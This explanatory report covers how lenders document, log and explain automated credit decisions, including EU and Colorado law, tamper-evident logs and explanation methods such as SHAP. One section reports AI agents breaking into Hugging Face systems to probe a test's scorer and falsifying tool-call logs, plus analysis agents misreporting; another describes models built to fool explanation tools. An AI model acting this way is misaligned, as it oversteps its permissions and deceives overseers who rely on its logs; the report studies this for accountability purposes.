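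A complete file would cover many of the questions in this section, but the provider writes it for the authorities. Article 11 gives neither the bank that uses the system nor the person it refuses a right to the file. The bank gets instructions for use, which *Article 13* on the Commission's site requires to be clear and comprehensible. They must cover the system's intended purpose, known risks, expected accuracy and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can provide information that helps explain its output.

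The file may also omit the threshold. If a software firm sells the scoring system and the bank sets the threshold at 60 points, the bank has to record its reasons itself, because the firm can document only its own choices.

*Article 18*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The period doesn't restart with each decision, so if a bank refuses someone a loan after using a system for nine years, the provider has to keep the documentation available for only one more year. Providers that are financial institutions keep the documentation with their other records under financial services law.

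Colorado's documentation requirements are less extensive. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's act requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and the categories of data used to train it, as far as they know them. Developers must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, and the information deployers need for their notices to consumers. The required information does not include the reasons for a developer's design choices.

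Colorado requires a developer to notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update likely to materially affect the system's output, and to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years. A company that builds a system only for its own use doesn't count as a developer, so a bank with an in-house model has only the deployer's duties.

### Rules for banks' models

Bank supervisors asked about models long before the AI Act. US banks used guidance on model risk management from 2011 until three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

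The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) retains the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts who know the subject criticise a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A bank should normally have a model validated before first using it, which includes assessing and documenting the main modelling choices, assumptions and judgements. If the need is urgent, the bank can start using the model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring. It should also understand the models it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code or data.

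This guidance is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover the invented lender's formula if staff chose the points by hand.

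It also excludes generative and agentic AI. A separate framework from the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, covers examiners' reviews of advanced AI, including its use in credit decisions. It has sections on permitted uses, documentation and independent challenge.

Canada has chosen a wider scope. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. During the consultation, firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad and expects firms to match their controls to each model's risk. The law firm Torys, in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), identifies comprehensive documentation and data governance as key components and warns banks' suppliers to expect stricter demands too.

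Banking rules can produce good records, but they are not designed mainly to protect applicants. The US guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. A model that wrongly refuses 200 reliable people costs a large bank very little, so it could pass a careful validation without anyone examining those refusals.

### How complete are the documents?

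The best evidence comes from public model cards, which are easy to collect in bulk. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The data are from October 2022, when more than half of the models on the site had no card. Of the cards examined, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The shares were higher for the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

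A newer study suggests that large gaps remain. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool checks for standard items of information and scores how many it finds. The average score was 19.5% for the items that belong in a model card, such as limitations and ethical considerations. About 39% of the models named their datasets. Nearly every file had something in the description field, but only 211 contained a meaningful description. The tool can miss information in linked papers or unusual formats, so the models may be somewhat better documented than these results suggest.

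Results also depend on what researchers count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards, a far higher share than the older study found with an evaluation section. Only about a fifth of the 100 covered interpretability, the topic closest to explaining a decision.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 index had new criteria and included some companies for the first time. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to publish. Companies were especially secretive about training data. They disclosed more about their tests, but often too little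 about the methods for others to repeat them.

None of these studies examined a bank's internal documentation. Most models on Hugging Face are never used to make decisions about people, and a lender's private files may be much better than a hobbyist's model card, but it is a problem that outsiders can't check.

### Does documentation become a paper exercise?

A company can fill in every form without understanding its system any better. When Erfan and colleagues checked description fields, almost all of the files would have passed a check for whether the field was empty, but only 211 passed a check for meaning. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each. The cards were useful summaries, and downloads rose moderately. But someone who had no part in building a model can't supply the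 developers' reasons, however complete the card looks.

Questionnaires have a similar flaw. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, note that the answers for two systems can be similar even when their faults are completely different. One company may never have chosen a measure of accuracy, while another may measure accuracy carefully but never have decided what level is acceptable. The study covered only nine systems, too few to show how common each fault is. Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes-or-no questions and asking engineers to describe what they did.

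Documents are harder to treat as a formality when a release depends on them. The lender could block any new version until the validator has signed the test report and the model's owner has answered each objection in writing. This only works if the validator has the power to refuse and the lender set the acceptable error rates before seeing the results. Software can do some of the routine work, such as recording every training run. But appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight* cautions that automation can mainly collect metrics and supporting information, and that people still have to interpret them and decide what to do.

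Outsiders can then check whether the documents are accurate. An auditor can pick a few past refusals, ask for the approved threshold, the version in use at the time and its test results, and check whether these records agree. This is much harder to prepare for than a questionnaire. The AI Act gives authorities access to the technical file, but providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance before release, with no independent body involved. An outsider may therefore first see the file after something has gone wrong.

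## What must be logged so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Development documents show which model, threshold and rules the lender approved, but not what happened to a particular applicant on a particular day. For that, the lender needs a decision record, meaning everything it stores about a single decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. Much of this record comes from logs, which are files where software records events as they happen.

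Suppose the invented lender refused the applicant on 3 March 2026. A sufficient record might look like this:

| What to store | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | Case 4471, 3 March 2026, 14:12 | Which log entries belong together, and which rules applied that day |
| Input as received | Annual income, total debts, payment history | Whether the lender had the right facts |
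| Input as processed | A, B and C all hold | Whether the software converted those facts correctly |
| Data sources | Application form, credit agency report of 3 March | Who has to correct a mistake |
| Model and software version | Version 1, with a joint penalty of 15 | Which formula produced the score |
| Settings and threshold | Approval from 60 points | Why this score led to a refusal |
| Output | 40, refuse | Whether a later replay gives the same result |
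| Rules applied afterwards | None | Whether the score or another rule decided the outcome |
| What the reviewer saw and did | Saw the score but no payslips; confirmed the refusal after 50 seconds | Whether a person could have noticed a mistake |

The lender needs the input in both forms because mistakes can arise between them. Another applicant with a recent missed payment enters monthly pay of 2,900 euros and debts of 14,500 euros. The software multiplies the pay by 12 to get 34,800 euros a year, so the debts are 41.7% of income. A, B and C all hold, and the lender refuses. But the applicant's employer pays 13 salaries a year, so the correct income is 37,700 euros and the debts are 38.5% of it. Only the missed payment should have counted, which gives a score of 75 and an approval. Nobody could find the mistake from a record that contained only "A, B, C".

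The time of the decision is also an input, because condition C looks back one year. If the first applicant missed the payment on 10 November 2025, C held in March 2026. An employee who reruns the case in December 2026 and lets the software use the current date will get 60 points and an approval, although the lender has changed nothing.

Many organisations apply further rules to a model's output. The lender might refuse everyone who already has two of its loans, whatever their score. It could then refuse someone with 70 points, and analysing the model would not explain why.

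Ordinary system logs often record little about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, times and versions is not enough where people and AI share the work. It proposes also recording who had authority at each point, when someone exercised oversight and who made the final decision. Its examples, an invented hiring process and a real dispute involving Air Canada, show what such a log could contain, but not whether busy staff would fill it in accurately.

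### Replaying a decision on the wrong version

Storing a decision means keeping the items in the table. Replaying it means running the same version of the system on the same input to see whether it gives the same output. Explaining it means telling someone what led to the outcome, in terms they can use. A lender could replay a large neural network's decision a hundred times, get an output of 40 each time and still not know what led to that output.

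Replay still matters for explanation, because the usual way to find out what would have changed a complex model's decision is to rerun the model on altered input. The result describes the version the lender reruns, even if a different version made the original decision.

On 1 June, the invented lender cuts the penalty for having both heavy debts and a missed payment from 15 points to 5. In September, the applicant asks what would have led to an approval. The log doesn't show which version of the scoring rules was used, so an employee uses the current one.

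| Applicant | Version used in March | Version since June |
|---|---|---|
| As they were | 40, refusal | 50, refusal |
| With a higher income | 50, refusal | 60, approval |
| Without the missed payment | 60, approval | 60, approval |

The June version also refuses the applicant, so the replay seems to confirm the decision. The employee then writes that a higher income alone would have brought approval. This is false, because with a higher income the applicant would have scored 50 on the version the lender used and still have been refused. If the log contained the original score of 40, and not only the refusal, the employee would at least notice that it didn't match the replay's score of 50.

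The June result is still useful for what Huang and Grote call recourse, since an applicant who wants to try again needs to know how the current version would assess them. To contest the March refusal, they need the result from the March version. The lender may have to run both versions and state clearly which one produced each result.

A version number only helps if the lender can still run that version. *Record-Keeping*, engineering guidance from the appliedAI Institute, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run of the process that creates a model, so that engineers can trace how a model was made. But retraining on the same data may not produce exactly the same model, so it is safer to keep the finished model file as well. The lender must also keep the surrounding software, since the mistake about the 13 salaries happened before the formula received any data.

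### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after release, and help deployers monitor it in use. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A provider of credit-scoring systems has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

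A legally non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, is more specific. It lists information that logs often contain, including the time of each action, the model's version and settings, the input and its source, and the output. Its example for a system that helps decide on promotions also includes the assessors' comments and the justification for the final decision. A log with all of this would come close to a full decision record.

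Driouich and colleagues list logging failures that include logs that do not link an input to its output, logs that omit the system version, and logs that cover only a sample of cases. Logging one decision in a hundred may be enough to monitor average accuracy, but it leaves the other 99 people with no record from which their decisions can be reconstructed.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep theirs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

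Six months is a short time to keep log entries that may be needed in a dispute. The Dun & Bradstreet dispute was still going on in 2025, six years after an Austrian court had ruled on it. The expert wanted comparable scores from the six months before the customer's score and the six months after it. A company that deletes each entry after six months could never produce this twelve-month list, because it never has more than six months of entries.

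From 1 January 2027, deployers in Colorado must keep, for at least three years after each decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance with the state's act. These may include version identifiers, change logs and notes on measures to reduce harm, but the act does not expressly mention the applicant's data or score. A lender could therefore keep records for the required three years and still be unable to reconstruct a refusal.

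### The standards are unfinished

Two technical standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and its European counterpart prEN 18229-1, should eventually give providers more detailed instructions on logging in AI systems. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one links it to the AI Act. Once the EU has formally recognised a European standard, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements.

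Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its last draft stage. The national standards bodies' ballot on prEN 18229-1 had opened only on 28 May, according to ISS (2026), Serbia's standards institute. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first standard to receive EU recognition under the Act, in October 2026, covers quality management instead.

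The European standard has also become narrower. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The draft's chapters group events by the purposes in Article 12, with no separate heading for events that would help explain a decision to the person affected. A provider could therefore follow the finished standard and still have to design much of the decision record on its own.

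### Detecting changes to a log

An organisation can alter the logs it keeps, so an applicant who contests a refusal has to trust that nobody changed the recorded score or model version after the complaint arrived. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash chain.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from some data. The same data always gives the same hash. If anyone changes even one digit, the hash becomes completely different, and with a good method nobody can construct other data that produces the old one. In a hash chain, each log entry carries the hash of the entry before it:

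hash of entry 102 = H(content of entry 102, hash of entry 101)

H is the method used to calculate each hash. Suppose entry 102 records the loan refusal, and someone later changes its score from 40 to 55. This changes the hash of entry 102, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 103. The person can replace that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 103, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 104. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes in every later entry.

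A computer can do that in seconds, so the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. The lender can solve this by sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every night. If anyone then rewrites an older entry, the hashes recomputed from the log will no longer match the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection.

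Such logs are tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because the lender can still change them but an outsider can detect the change. The chain does not ensure that the original entries are true. If the credit agency wrongly reported a missed payment, the log will preserve the mistake. A decision that was never logged will also be missing from the chain, although the lender could find the gap by comparing the log with its numbered applications.

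### How long to keep personal data

Data protection law often conflicts with the need for full records. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and must delete or anonymise it when that need ends. A lender's full record of a decision contains the applicant's income, debts and payment history. A stored payslip may also reveal their church tax or trade union fees, which the model never used. The longer the lender keeps this data, the more people a leak could harm. But if the lender deletes it too early, the applicant may be unable to prove that the decision was wrong.

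The AI Act doesn't resolve this conflict, since its six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The lender can reduce the problem by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It can usually keep model versions, thresholds and business rules for many years, because they contain no data about the applicant. It can delete the applicant's data once the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed, and suspend the deletion if the applicant contests the decision.

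Deletion would break a hash chain that contained the personal data itself. The lender can avoid this by keeping the data in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. Someone could still work out an applicant's income by hashing every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the lender can add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and later delete the number together with the data. After that deletion, the chain will still show that a decision took place on 3 March, but nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision.

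### When suppliers hold part of the record

A lender that buys its scores may receive only a number, such as 40. Jankov and Piernot observe that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind the result. They add that suppliers update and replace the models they host, so a system a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. The lender might not know that it needs to ask for an older version.

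Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs, so a cloud company that only hosts the system has no duty to keep logs under either article.

In Colorado, deployers and developers must keep records for three years, but a deployer's period starts with the decision and a developer's starts when it creates the record. Suppose a developer documents a new version of its system in January 2027, and a bank uses that version to refuse someone a loan in December 2029. The developer may discard its documentation in January 2030, while the bank must keep its own records of the refusal until December 2032. The applicant can ask the bank for the version number, but the bank has to disclose it only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

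A lender can deal with many of these problems in its contract with the supplier. It can require the supplier to send a version identifier with every score, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available for replay. Both companies should also use the same case number, or they may struggle to match a refusal with the score behind it. A small lender has little power to demand all this from a large AI company, but it should at least store everything it sends and receives.

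### What language models and agents add

A language model's behaviour can change when the text it receives changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender uses one to read payslips and summarise each application for the reviewer. To reconstruct a summary, someone would need all the text the model received (the prompt), including the lender's standing instructions and the applicant's documents. If a manager adds "treat irregular income as unreliable" to the instructions, the summaries could immediately become much harsher.

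Many systems also search a collection of documents and insert relevant passages into the prompt. The record should contain the passages themselves, because a link may later lead to different text. If the lender rewrote its credit policy in June, a link in the March record would open rules that didn't exist at the time of the refusal.

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with other software. One agent might request a credit report, calculate the debt ratio and pass the case to a second agent, which drafts the letter. For each request to other software, known as a tool call, the log needs to show the exact request, the response and the time. If the first agent requested the credit report with the wrong date of birth, it could have received a stranger's report. If every later step was correct, only the record of that tool call would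 reveal the mistake.

Messages between agents matter for the same reason. The credit report may list one missed payment, while the first agent tells the second that there were "several". Someone with only the credit report and the final letter could see that the letter was wrong, but not which agent introduced the error.

The software that carries out the tool calls should write these entries, since an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. A log can also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, but this text may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

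### Why the same input can give different answers

Even with a complete record, a language model may answer differently the second time, partly because its output is deliberately randomised. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, an exact replay also requires the seed, the number from which the software generated its random choices.

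In practice, answers often varied at temperature zero too, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and all the text after it may change.

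In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified the main reason the order of the additions varied. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and standard software arranged the calculations differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer to a lender's request could therefore depend on how busy the service was. In one test, the researchers gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the new version was slower.

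The work showed that an organisation can get exact replays if it runs the model itself, keeps the software and hardware the same and accepts the loss of speed. Many engineers had regarded the variation as an unavoidable result of doing many calculations at once. With a model that a supplier hosts, exact replay is possible only if the supplier offers it and hasn't retired the model. The lender should therefore store every output in full, because it may never be able to reproduce them.

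A replay that gives a different answer doesn't prove that the record is false. The lender could run the same payslip through the model 100 times and find that it misreads the income three times. That would show the model could have misread it on 3 March, but only the stored output could show whether it did.

### How much an investigation could establish from agents' logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their investigation is an unusually well-documented attempt to reconstruct events from agents' logs, although the incident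 was not a decision about a person.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning text. From these they could establish how many agents had communicated (roughly 1,200), how many had taken part in the attack (about 700), and the order of the main events.

The logs had several weaknesses:

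- The investigators had to reconstruct the times of events, so their timeline may contain small errors.
- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and some seemed to break off early. The investigators estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.
- In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out that agents had also altered logs undetected.
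- OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted. They saw no evidence to the contrary, but had to take the company's word for it.

The three people also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents and checked what they could by hand. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An organisation that logs everything may also have too much to read when a complaint arrives, so it should make sure that staff can find the entries for one case without searching the whole log.

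The investigators were most cautious about motive. Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had the agents' reasoning text, which most investigators don't have, but they still had to infer the motive from it. People's motives have to be inferred too. The lender's log shows that the reviewer confirmed the refusal after 50 seconds, but not whether they agreed with the score or just wanted to get through the day's cases.

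## How do post-hoc methods explain a complex model's decision?

If a lender has kept the model that made a decision, it can rerun the model with different inputs and see how the output changes. Most post-hoc methods do this systematically. Four of the best known are LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors. None of them requires access to the model's inner workings, so they work on neural networks and purchased models as well as on the invented lender's formula.

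### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may behave simply around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Create many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or changing figures in an application.
2. Run the model on each version.
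3. Give more weight to the versions that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features.
5. Present the weights of the simple model as the explanation.

The weights estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the output near this case. LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear there, meaning each feature adds or subtracts about the same amount whatever the other features are. The invented formula breaks this assumption because a missed payment subtracts 5 points without heavy debts and 20 with them.

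The result therefore depends on how much weight LIME gives to cases that differ from the applicant's. If it uses only the applicant and the three versions with one condition removed, heavy debts subtract 25 points and the missed payment 20. If it gives all eight kinds of applicant equal weight, heavy debts subtract 17.5 points and the missed payment 12.5. Low income subtracts 10 points either way.

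The narrow version fits its four cases perfectly but would mislead anyone who applied it to cases further away. It implies that removing both the heavy debts and the missed payment would raise the score by 45 points to 85, but the formula gives 70. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some models are too irregular around a case for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing users that figure.

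### SHAP

SHAP compares the applicant with a reference applicant and divides the difference between their scores among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members.

Suppose the reference applicant has none of the three conditions and scores 80. SHAP adds the real applicant's low income (A), heavy debts (B) and missed payment (C) to this profile one at a time and records how the score changes. The order matters because whichever of B and C is added second also triggers the 15-point joint penalty. SHAP therefore averages each condition's effect over every possible order.

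| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| A, C, B | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| B, A, C | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| B, C, A | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| C, A, B | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| C, B, A | −10 | −25 | −5 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−17.5** | **−12.5** |

The three averages add up to −40, which is the whole difference between 80 and 40. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

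F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the second bracket is the effect of adding i to the group. |S| is the number of features in the group, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

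Heavy debts come first in 2 of the 6 orders, after A alone in 1, after C alone in 1, and after both A and C in 2. Their contribution is 2/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × (−10) + 1/6 × (−25) + 2/6 × (−25) = −17.5.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value formula gives additive explanations with three properties. The contributions add up to the model's output, an absent feature contributes nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature matters more, that feature's contribution doesn't fall. Their proof doesn't determine which reference to use or which output to explain.

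| What SHAP explains | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | An applicant with none of the conditions (80) | −10 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| The score | An applicant with only a missed payment (75) | −10 | −25 | 0 |
| The score | The average of the two kinds who only just passed (62.5) | 0 | −12.5 | −10 |
| The decision (approval = 1, refusal = 0) | An applicant with none of the conditions (1) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

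In the second row, the missed payment contributes nothing because the reference applicant has one too, so the heavy debts account for the full joint penalty. Low income is absent from the third row because the reference applicants also have low incomes, and from the fourth because it never changes the outcome.

In practice, the reference is usually an average over many past applicants. SHAP then needs values to put in place of the features it leaves out. One option is to take them from randomly chosen people, but this can produce applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The other option is to use only people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features. SHAP could then attribute part of the decision to a postcode because it helps to predict someone's debts, even if the model never uses postcodes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in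 *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two options agree only when the features are independent of one another, which is rarely true of facts about people.

Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computing. Three features have only eight combinations, but the twelve criteria in SCHUFA's new score would have 4,096, and for 250 features the number of combinations would be 76 digits long. Programs such as Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

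### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of telling someone that they were refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program searches for the input closest to the person's own that leads to the other outcome. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the person, so the lender does not have to describe the model.

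For the refused applicant, removing the low income gives a score of 50, which is still a refusal. Removing the heavy debts gives 65 and removing the missed payment gives 60, both high enough for approval, so the applicant has two true counterfactual explanations. Suppose the applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 18,000. They could repay 6,000 euros, or wait about eight months until the missed payment is more than a year old. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures distance, and there is no neutral measure. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals in many situations, chosen partly by what the person can change.

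A program may also treat features as if they change separately when they don't. If this applicant's income rose to 36,000 euros, A would no longer hold, but debts would still be 50% of income and the lender would still refuse. At 45,000 euros, debts would be 40% of income, so neither A nor B would hold and the score would be 75. The statement that a higher income alone would not have helped is therefore true only while debts remain above 40% of income.

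### Anchors

LIME doesn't show which other cases its explanation applies to. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, tried to solve this problem in *Anchors* (2018) with if-then rules, called anchors, that almost guarantee an outcome whatever the person's other features are. They judge a rule by its precision, which is the share of the cases it covers that have the predicted outcome, and its coverage, which is the share of all cases it applies to.

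The search starts with an empty rule. At each step, the program adds the condition that raises the estimated precision most, and it stops when the precision is high enough (at least 95% in the paper). In one of the paper's examples, a model predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. The rule "credit score of 649 or less" was enough to anchor a prediction of a bad loan.

Suppose the invented lender's eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender refuses two of the eight kinds, so an empty rule has a precision of 25%. The rule "heavy debts" has a precision of 50%, because the lender refuses two of the four kinds with heavy debts. "Heavy debts and a missed payment" has a precision of 100%, so it is an anchor. It covers a quarter of all cases and leaves out income.

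The rule depends on the cases the program samples. If 96 of every 100 sampled applicants had missed a payment, "heavy debts" alone would pass the 95% test, and the explanation would omit the missed payment that also led to the refusal. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, adds that anchors require dividing continuous features such as income into bands, which loses detail. If the model is very complex, the search may find no suitable rule. An anchor also doesn't show how close the applicant came to approval.

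### Which reasons should the lender give?

All the explanations of the loan refusal above are correct, but they would lead to different letters to the applicant. If the lender used SHAP with the reference applicant who has missed a payment, its letter would give heavy debts and low income as the reasons for the refusal. It would leave out the missed payment, although the applicant would have got the loan without it, and include income, although a modest pay rise would not have changed the decision.

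A lender that can choose the reference after a complaint arrives can therefore choose the reasons too. It would be safer for the lender to approve the reference together with the model, write down why it is suitable, and store it in the decision record with every attribution. For a refused applicant, people who were only just approved are often a sensible reference, because the comparison shows what separated the applicant from an approval. In the United States, Regulation B's commentary accepts a similar comparison.

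Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They propose a ten-item checklist that researchers can use to report the choices behind their results. But some of these choices suit a given purpose better than others. An engineer who wants to know what the model responds to can use an average applicant as the reference. A letter that explains a refusal should at least include the facts that would have reversed the decision.

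### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were concerned when methods named different features as the most important, ranked features differently or disagreed about whether a feature helped or hurt. Differences in the numbers alone didn't concern them, because the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

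The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. The other four methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each input. The results varied widely:

- On data about US criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some of the defendants.
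- On German credit data with twenty features, the methods generally disagreed more.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the loan example, SHAP and the narrow version of LIME give different figures for heavy debts, but neither is wrong, because they measure different things. Disagreement becomes a problem when people assume the methods measure the same thing and have no good way to choose between the results.

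A second part of the study suggests that they often don't. The researchers showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations. Those who chose one mostly did so because they preferred the method's theory or its more recent publication, because the result matched their intuition, or because they believed LIME and SHAP suited data in tables. Matching intuition is a particularly poor reason, since the explanation may be needed to show that the model does something unexpected. Of the 14 people who said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86%) either relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, though the group is too small for the exact percentage to mean much.

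*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them, and letting developers control how much. A lender could then get fewer contradictory explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Models built to hide what they do

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest company could exploit this. They built models that based decisions purely on race or gender when the input looked real, and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations then mostly described the harmless behaviour.

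The researchers tried this on data about defendants, crime rates in US communities and German loan applicants. In LIME's explanations, the harmless feature replaced race as the most important one in every test case on the first two datasets, and replaced gender in 91% of cases on the third. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The deception worked in 84% to 100% of cases with one harmless feature, but in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets tested with two harmless features. The models built to fool SHAP also made the intended biased decision in only 75% to 91% of real cases.

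These models were deliberately extreme, and the study gives no evidence that any lender has done this, but it shows that a regulator shouldn't clear a model of discrimination just because race and gender are missing from its explanations. The models' decisions about real people were still visibly biased, so comparing approval rates for men and women would have exposed the bias.

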